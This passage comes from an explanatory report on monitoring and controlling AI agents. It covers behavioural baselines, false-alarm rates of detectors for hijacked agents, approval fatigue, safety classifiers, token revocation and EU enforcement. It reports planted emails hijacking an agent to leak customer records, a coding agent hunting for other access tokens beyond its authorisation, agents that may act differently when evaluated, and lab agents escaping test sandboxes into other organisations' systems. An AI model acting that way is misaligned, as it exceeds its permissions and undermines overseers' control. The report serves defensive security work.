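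Asking users for fewer approvals can make each approval riskier. Prudentia, for example, can ask a user to declare an email trustworthy instead of approving each action that follows from it. If the email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user doesn't notice it, the agent will treat that item as trusted too.

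## Detecting unusual behaviour and intervening

The controls described so far depend on somebody setting the right limit in advance. An agent can stay within every limit and still do something far outside its usual work, such as opening 900 customer records on a night when it would normally open 40. A monitor can detect this by comparing the agent's activity with a behavioural baseline, a model of what the agent normally does, and raising an alert when the difference is large enough. The alert doesn't stop the agent or undo its actions, so a person or another program still has to pause the agent, withdraw its access or repair the damage.

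### Building a baseline

Dorothy Denning set out the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which dealt with people using shared computers. Her system records each action, who took it, what it affected and when. From these records it builds a statistical profile of each user and reports activity that departs from it. Denning assumed that people who break into a computer, or abuse it from inside, use it in abnormal ways.

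The simplest profiles use an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much a quantity usually varies. Suppose the office agent opens an average of 40 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If the company sets the limit at four standard deviations above the average, the monitor raises an alert on any day with more than 80. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that no more than 1/4², or 6.25%, of days fall that far from the average, whatever the pattern of variation. The true share is usually much smaller, but a company with 1,000 profiles would still get an average of one false alert a day if each profile produced one every 1,000 days.

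A baseline can also capture the order of events, which a count of records opened does not. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) built baselines from the order of a program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Their method records which calls follow which within a short window, and it works the same way on an agent's tool calls.

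Suppose a normal refund takes five calls: find the email, open the account, read the charges, issue the refund and write a reply. With a window that covers the next three calls, the baseline stores nine ordered pairs, such as "issue the refund" two calls after "open the account". If the agent exports the customer list instead of issuing a refund, four of the nine pairs in the new run are missing from the baseline, a mismatch of 44%. The company decides how large a mismatch should trigger an alert.

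Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on sendmail, a program that delivers mail, by sending 112 messages chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries in the baseline, so sendmail was far more regular than the researchers had expected. Other common programs differed from sendmail's baseline in roughly 5% to 32% of sequences. The method also detected several known attacks.

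The method ignores the details of each call, so an $8,000 refund would match the office agent's baseline just as closely as an $80 one. Forrest and colleagues also expected it to have difficulty detecting an intruder who had logged in with someone else's password.

Monitoring agents requires records that connect each action with its cause. OpenAI recommends logging at least who started the task, which agent ran it, the relevant policy, each tool action and its destination, any approvals, and what changed as a result. These facts come from several places. A gateway in front of a tool records the attempted action and the authority behind it, security software on the machine records the machine's condition, and the harness can often provide the action's purpose. OpenAI advises against collecting every prompt and document, because the logs could then leak private data. The Australian Cyber Security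 Centre and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. Such a review could have prevented the deletion of firewall logs in the agencies' scenario about an update agent.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful actions and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless action in 1,000. On an average day it will flag

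10 × 0.99 = 9.9 harmful actions and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones.

The company gets about 1,010 alerts, of which about 10 are real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, more than a full day's work for ten people.

Most people expect a detector that is "99% accurate" to be right most of the time. They overlook how rare the harmful actions are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In general, if a share π of actions is harmful, the detector catches a share *d* of those and its false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are real is

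π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates how reliable alerts would be at a small computer installation where 20 of 1,000,000 daily log records came from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%. If the detector caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can do.

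The same is true of the company's agents. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would give the analysts one more real alert every ten days, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would spare them 900 false alerts every day. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless actions.

Even that many false alarms might be too many. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he used studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and other plants. They suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false.

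Scoring whole tasks instead of single actions helps only if the detector can use a task's other actions to determine that a suspicious-looking one is harmless. If each task has 50 actions, the company's agents complete 20,000 tasks a day. A detector that flags a task whenever any of its actions looks suspicious will flag 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, of harmless tasks if false alarms occur independently. That is still about 975 false alerts a day.

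### Why agents are hard to profile

Security teams already use baselines of normal behaviour for employees, who tend to keep regular hours and use the same few applications. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam, which sells behavioural monitoring, points out that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. or call dozens of services within seconds. Whitelaw recommends asking whether an action is unusual for that agent. This works only if the agent has a usual pattern of behaviour.

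Sendmail had a consistent pattern of behaviour because it did one job with fixed code. An office agent may handle refunds on Monday, correct addresses on Tuesday and compile a report on Wednesday. If its baseline covers only refunds, the address corrections will trigger alerts. If the baseline is broad enough for all three jobs, many harmful combinations of their steps will also go undetected. Forrest and colleagues described the same trade-off for programs.

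The company could keep a separate baseline for each kind of task, but a single task may be too short to judge. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a behavioural detector that starts scoring only at the 20th event in a session. Such a detector would never score anything if it started afresh for each five-call refund. Runs on the AgentDojo benchmark also last only three to five calls, so the researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. The detector could then score 61% of events, compared with 10% in sessions of about 20 calls.

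Baselines also go out of date. Forrest and colleagues rebuilt theirs for each operating system and configuration they tried. Replacing an agent's model can change its behaviour more than that, because the new model may make different calls, or the same calls in another order, for an identical request. If an update changed 1% of a million daily actions to ones missing from the baseline, the monitor could raise 10,000 alerts on the first day. Before switching models, a company could run a standard set of tasks with the new model and rebuild the baseline from the results, much as Forrest and colleagues did with their test messages. Updating the baseline automatically takes less work, but gradually worsening behaviour may then come to count as normal.

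Some harmful actions don't look unusual. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log in which a coding agent, trying to help, went further than its user wanted. In one, the agent met a login error and began searching files for other access tokens. Coding agents routinely investigate errors and read configuration files. Anthropic notes that overreach like this is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving carried past what the user authorised.

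Authorised and unauthorised activity can be identical in every respect that a behavioural monitor measures. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, compares an agent with an ordinary program that runs the same script and has the same pattern of network connections, but connects to a different remote service. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both or neither. The study's detector also checks the identity of the service, so it flags only the agent. The unapproved subscription renewal poses the same problem because it looks like any other payment.

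### Detectors tested on agents' records

Published results for agent detectors can look excellent. *TraceAegis* (2025) reports that its detector, which checks an agent's steps against stable units of normal work, outperforms several general-purpose language models. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis has an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. Another detector in the same comparison flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

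About half of the runs in TraceAegis's test were abnormal, which makes a high F1 score much easier to achieve than it would be if attacks were rare. If a detector catches 94% of attacks in such a test and 94% of its alerts are real, it must also flag 6% of harmless runs. If only 2% of runs are attacks, 24% of the same detector's alerts will be real. At one attack per 1,000 runs, the share falls to 1.5%.

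Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same weakness in all eleven evaluations they examined. Where a test included normal runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only one tested attackers who adapted to the detector.

The researchers then ran their own tests on recorded agent sessions from AgentDrift, a synthetic dataset, and from AgentDojo. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The table assumes that attackers have hijacked 2% of sessions.

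| Detector | Test data | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Order of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 188 | 9.6% |
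| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 55 | 32.0% |

The detector in the first row has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it has an 87.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session, but it still raises about 12 false alerts for every real one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of those meant to be hard to distinguish from attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged eight times as many harmless sessions on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo, so a company can't assume that a vendor's false-alarm rate will apply to its own agents.

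Detectors trained on the AgentDrift collection scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing (0.5). One detector that used the full text of each session had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, but largely by picking up traces of how the data had been generated. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and in fewer than 5% of attacked ones.

Unfamiliar tools also caused false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the detector that reads the order of calls flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions, up from 4.5%. Randomly hiding some names during training kept the rate between about 5% and 7%. A company that adds a connector should therefore retest its detector and ask whether the vendor trained it to handle unfamiliar tools.

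*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a 2026 study, gives results for broader security logs, which cover people, software accounts and running programs. Baselines used alone caught 56% of attacks, but only 38% of those involving software accounts, and raised 317 false alerts a day. With a limit of ten false alerts a day, they caught 7% of all attacks. A detector based on sequences caught 58% but raised 14,000 false alerts a day, and the researchers left it out of their default system.

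Narrower baselines, which tracked how much data each account read from each table at each hour of the day, did much better. They found 29 of 39 data thefts that were visible in only one log, and added no false alerts. A version that ignored the time of day raised alerts about nightly backups. For the office agent, a baseline for the number of customer records it opens each hour may well be more useful than a general model of its behaviour.

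Most of these tests score a record after the session has ended, when the harm may already be done. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a specialised model that checks an agent as it works and halts it before the next step if something looks wrong. It also reports that general-purpose models struggled to recognise abnormal runs. Halting early limits the damage, but each false alarm interrupts someone's work.

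### Human approval and fatigue

A company can have a person approve each risky action before it happens, instead of waiting for an alert. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files, and users can still choose that mode. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) later reported 97%.

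If 97% of requests were safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

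The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. But real users also look for ways to avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule to automatically allow some shell commands.

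People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual requests. Some will have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach rather than because they saw a danger, but the difference suggests that they were reading the plans. A company could therefore ask for approval once, before a consequential step, and show the amount and recipient. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

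Anthropic's alternative is to have a separate model, called a classifier, review the actions. In August 2026 the company made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised that to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the result is a poor guide to subtler cases.

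In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

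The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, a million ordinary actions would produce 4,000 false alarms, too many for analysts to handle as alerts. However, a blocked agent receives the refusal as a tool result and usually finds another way to do the work, so most false alarms lead to just one retry. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. A company can tolerate many more false alarms when most of them only make the agent retry, provided that the agent's alternative is also safe.

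### Stopping a task and revoking its access

Researchers connected detection to an automatic response long before AI agents existed. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) described a system that watched every running program and delayed or aborted any unusual system calls it made. Delays are useful when the evidence is uncertain, because they slow an attack without stopping a harmless program.

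Operators can respond to agents in a similar range of ways. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI would limit automated responses to containment steps that people have approved beforehand, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. In the earlier example, if 99% of alerts are false, stopping the task at every alert would interrupt about 1,000 harmless tasks a day. It makes more sense to hold one email after a weak signal and stop the agent after a strong one.

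OpenAI points out that stopping a task and revoking its credentials are separate operations. Suppose that at 14:00 a planted email causes the office agent to start sending a stranger one customer record every ten seconds. The agent also submits a batch of refunds to the payment service and starts a helper agent with its own token. The monitor raises an alert at 14:05, and an analyst stops the task at 14:20.

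The emails stop, but the helper is still running on another server and its token is valid until 15:00. The analyst revokes all the tokens connected with the task. Services that check each token with the server that issued it will now reject the helper. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they may accept the helper's token for another 40 minutes unless the company also notifies them. The payment service is still processing the refunds, which it accepted while the agent's token was valid, so somebody has to cancel that batch separately.

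If responders revoked the tokens without stopping the task, the agent could keep working with data already in its prompt and files already on its machine, and it might use any other credential it had found. OpenAI therefore advises responders to revoke the tokens and stop the task, then confirm that any work the agent started elsewhere has ended. It also recommends revoking only the access necessary to contain the problem, so that the company's other agents can continue.

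By the time the analyst acted, 120 customer records had left the company, including 30 before the alert. The company can restore a changed address from a backup and may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's record. If the records contained passwords, changing them would make the stolen copies useless, but the company has no similar remedy for a medical history or home address.

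Monitoring is therefore better suited to effects that can be reversed. When an effect can't be reversed, the company needs to delay the action long enough for an alert to stop it. If the mail server held the agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, and the monitor froze the queue when it raised the alert at 14:05, no records would leave. Customers would get their replies ten minutes later, which most billing departments could accept.

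An alert also has to reach someone with the knowledge and authority to act, as OpenAI's handling of the alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion showed. OpenAI's guide recommends recording, for each agent, who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent can resume. It divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. During recovery, responders need logs that connect the person who started the task with the agent, its actions and their effects. Otherwise they may not be able to tell whether an attempt succeeded or the controls blocked it.

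### How many organisations are ready

Many organisations lack a full record of what their AI agents do. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Seventy per cent said that AI now decides and acts on its own in matters that needed a person's sign-off a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

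Commenting on the results in the article, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says that organisations plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products that contain intrusions by restricting connections between systems, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The figures are also self-reported, and the drop from 84% to 49% shows how much the answer depends on the wording of the question.

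A company that can audit an agent may still be unable to stop it in time. OpenAI recommends practising the response to an incident before giving agents broad autonomy, including a drill in which an agent tries to transfer sensitive data. For the office agent, the security team could plant fictitious customer records, start a task that tries to send them to an address the company controls, and count how many arrive before the task has stopped and every service rejects the agent's access tokens.

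## Whether to govern behaviour or limit access: the positions and official guidance

Most specialists would secure an agent with both access limits and behavioural checks. They disagree about which should come first, how much freedom an agent should have once both are in place, and whether software that only estimates risk should be able to stop an agent's work.

### The case for governing behaviour

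A valid credential shows that a system recognises an agent, but not that anyone authorised what the agent is about to do. OpenAI's guide for security managers opens with this point and illustrates it with the unapproved subscription renewal.

Oswal and Cadeddu argue that engineers designed existing access systems for people, who stay at a company for years, and for services, which run for months and make requests that can be predicted from their code. An agent may exist for a single task. Its model chooses actions as it goes, so nobody can list them all when writing the policy. Ordinary network rules are also too coarse to control which payments an agent may make.

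Some violations arise only from the order of the steps, as when the office agent reads the payroll file and then emails a supplier. An access rule that keeps no record of earlier steps can't distinguish this from a harmless use of the same two permissions. Kaptein and colleagues designed their system to take earlier steps into account, as did Tallam.

In SecurityWeek's *Rethinking Security for Agentic AI*, Etay Maor of the security vendor Cato Networks calls for a shift from static policies to governing behaviour in real time. He argues that most agents need private data, untrusted content and external communication to work effectively. If so, Willison's advice to remove one of the three would make many agents ineffective, and companies would have to supervise how agents use all three. Maor would also keep some fixed limits.

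Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the argument. Oswal and Cadeddu describe their own company's product, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with a company that has built a policy engine. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if customers believe that good supervision makes it safe to delegate more. The point about the order of steps holds regardless of who makes it, but how well a product handles such cases has to be measured, and neither Maor's article nor Oswal and Cadeddu's paper reports a measured reduction in harm.

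### The case for limiting access first

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Suppose a company accidentally left a folder of employment contracts open to all staff years ago. Few employees would find it, but an agent searching with an employee's access might find it in seconds and quote from it. The company needs to correct the folder's permissions, because monitoring the agent would still leave the folder open to all staff.

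Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, similarly advises security teams to reframe what they already know and give agents their own identities, controls and accountability. Earlier cases support this view, since Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 and the thieves who stole Drift's tokens did not have to deceive a language model.

Hard limits also still work after someone has deceived the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a planted instruction may do little harm in a tightly sandboxed agent with few permissions, but could lead to data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials. The forum advises against relying on detection alone, because text in the prompt cannot override a limit enforced outside the model. David C and Willison reach similar conclusions.

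Judgements of behaviour are much less certain. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, most alerts were false when attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that an intruder using a stolen agent identity may go unnoticed until something clearly abnormal happens, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

Some holders of this position also sell the remedy, including Illumio and Rittenhouse's employer, AWS.

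The main weakness of limiting access is that an agent with a broad job needs broad permissions. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build agents, acknowledges that hard limits alone may not balance security and usefulness well. It suggests adding classifiers that flag likely attacks.

### How far the two approaches conflict

A behavioural rule can prevent harm only if some component can refuse the agent's request. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an authorisation decision made after the effect as a report rather than a control. Refusing a request is an access decision, and the gateway or server that checks the agent's credential can make it. If a company buys a behavioural monitor and still lets the agent connect directly to the mail server, the monitor can report a harmful email but cannot stop it.

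Access policies can also depend on history, as Brewer and Nash's rule does and NIST's zero-trust architecture allows. The table shows how a mail server could use progressively more information to decide whether to send one of the office agent's emails.

| Information available | What the mail server can decide |
|---|---|
| The agent's identity | Whether this agent may send email at all |
| The request | Whether it may write to this address |
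| The task | Whether this task includes writing to this customer |
| The execution path | Whether it may write after opening another customer's record |
| A behavioural baseline | Whether the email is unusual enough to hold |

People usually regard checks on identity and address as access control, and checks on the path and the baseline as behavioural governance, though all of them determine whether the mail server sends the email. It is more useful to distinguish checks that establish facts from checks that make estimates. The server can establish whether an address is on a list or whether the agent has opened a particular record, but it can only estimate whether an email is suspiciously unusual. It can establish whether an email belongs to the task if somebody has written down the task's limits; otherwise it has to estimate.

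Monitoring can also help a company narrow an agent's access. If the logs show that a purchasing agent has not amended a contract for six months, the company can withdraw that permission with little effect on the agent's work.

### The remaining disagreements

A company with a limited budget still has to choose which control to add first. Suppose the office agent can read 10,000 customer records but needs only 200, and a planted email causes it to send out everything it can read. Restricting the agent to those 200 records limits the loss to 200. If the company instead buys a monitor that stops nine in ten such attacks before any data leaves, the average loss falls to 1,000 records per attack, but one attack in ten still takes all 10,000. With both controls, the average loss is 20 records per attack and the worst case is 200.

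In this example, restricting access is the better first step because most of the access is unnecessary. If the agent's job were to analyse all 10,000 records, the same restriction would stop it from doing that job. The company would then have to close the agent's outbound routes or check what it sends.

The disagreement about autonomy is harder to settle by calculation. OpenAI recommends "governed agent autonomy", in which a company gives an agent more access as evidence accumulates that the agent's limits work. The six agencies also recommend expanding access gradually, but would keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent in OpenAI's example pays routine invoices without human approval. A company following the agencies' advice would first have to justify treating supplier payments as low-risk. Both positions fit the incentives of those who hold them. OpenAI earns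 more when its customers delegate more, and a security agency is more likely to be blamed for a breach than for work that companies could have given to an agent but didn't.

Specialists also disagree about whether a probabilistic judge, such as a second model that reviews actions, should be allowed to block an agent. OpenAI says a review model can point out ambiguity and recommend escalation, but should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Anthropic lets a classifier block actions by default in Claude Code. The agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they start.

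The risk depends on whether the classifier replaces a hard limit or adds to it. If Anthropic's classifier reviews only actions that the hard limits already allow, a miss leaves a company no worse off than having no classifier. But if the company removes a hard limit because it trusts the classifier, actions that the limit would have blocked can succeed when the classifier misses them.

Wrongly blocking an action usually causes only a delay, but it can sometimes do more harm. If a judge stops an agent halfway through moving accounts between two databases, it could leave both incomplete. The company can reduce this risk by having the judge review the whole move before it begins, or by making sure the databases can reverse a partial move.

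### The joint guidance of six agencies

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced the guidance on 1 May under the title *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The US National Security Agency co-wrote it.

The agencies advise organisations to manage agent security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They reason that agents run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other software. To control access, they recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for every request. They also recommend that agents present fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call.

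To govern behaviour, the agencies recommend using rules or baselines to detect unusual patterns and trigger an alert or a pause. They also advise operators to compare an agent's current objective with the approved one before the agent acts, and to check its reports against system logs. The agencies therefore endorse both governing behaviour and limiting access, but their prerequisites for introducing agents are mostly access controls and secure development practices, such as strong authentication, least privilege and credentials that expire when the job is complete.

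The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. If all the agents run the same model, text that deceives one may deceive the others, so their agreement may add little protection.

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the office agent, which handles customer records and pays refunds. The company could still use an agent to draft answers to general questions from its published help pages. The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether using another solution, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk.

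The agencies advise this caution because they consider current evaluation methods so limited that reliably validating an agent's security is nearly impossible. They advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour until methods and standards mature. But they observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where many tasks are sensitive and not low-risk. The guidance recommends classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it does not define "low-risk" precisely, so two organisations could follow it and still disagree about which tasks qualify.

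### NIST's initiative and the OWASP list

The US standards institute, NIST, has taken a different approach with its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to help organisations adopt agents widely and with confidence. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched it in February to work on industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The centre also asked for public comments on agent security, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the responses in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.

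The initiative's stated aims are compatible with the agencies' advice, though they do not include restricting agents to low-risk work. The agencies want organisations to limit their use of agents partly because standards are immature, and the initiative is meant to produce better ones. For now, the joint guidance is more practical for a company deciding what its agent may do.

OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of serious software security risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. A company can use this list of risks to look for gaps in its defences, but it does not settle whether to spend first on access or monitoring. The agencies include the agentic list among their further resources. They also warn that OWASP's separate 2025 list for language models concentrates on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents.

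OpenAI's guide cites the agentic list and suggests eight kinds of attack or failure for companies to test. One is abuse of an agent's identity, which is mainly an access problem. Another is a combination of approved tools that produces an unintended effect. A third is harmful text that persists in an agent's memory and influences later tasks, which a company might miss if it tested each session separately.

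None of these documents is legally binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers require. A supplier may therefore have to follow a voluntary standard to win a contract.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act is binding. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models cover them. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and most agents are built on one.

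The table lists the duties most relevant to agents as of December 2026, based on the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

| Who or what the rules cover | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
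| Providers of the most advanced models | Also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Chatbots and other interactive systems | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment | Manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
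| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Similar duties | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The Act currently imposes few duties on a company that runs an office agent on somebody else's model. If the agent writes to customers by itself, the customers must be told that they are dealing with AI. The Act does not limit how many mailboxes the agent may open or require a behavioural baseline. If the company used an agent to screen job applicants, the rules on high-risk systems could apply from December 2027.

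Other laws apply whether or not the software is an agent. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already requires appropriate security for customers' personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act will require hardware and software products to be secure by design, and the European Commission (2026) expects it to apply by the end of 2027.

Providers of the most advanced models have duties that relate more directly to agent security. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. If the model does pose such a risk, the provider's risk management must cover its use in agents.

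### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has been examining the incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. That account comes originally from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

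Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the office's requests to AI companies cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so the Commission is asking about containment as well as behaviour.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

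The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July that the unit responsible had 36 people. Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that fines are the most the office can impose and that it cannot keep a model off the European market.

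### The disputed research exemption

The Act may not cover the tests. Apollo Research explains that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. MLex notes that the exemption does not extend to real-world testing. However, it is unclear whether a test counts as real-world if the developer meant it to stay in a sandbox and the agent got out.

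Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the Act does not cover the incidents. The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If so, a developer could have duties under the Act before it sells a model. Apollo Research also sees a case for applying the Act once a company deploys a system internally. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

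Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case does not give companies enough legal certainty. He argues that the danger begins once the technology exists, even before a company releases it, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption covered agents that escape their tests. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the Act already applies once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

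The outcome matters most to companies that develop and test their own models. A business that runs an agent on a commercially available model is unlikely to benefit from the exemption, because the model is already on the market and the agent is in service.
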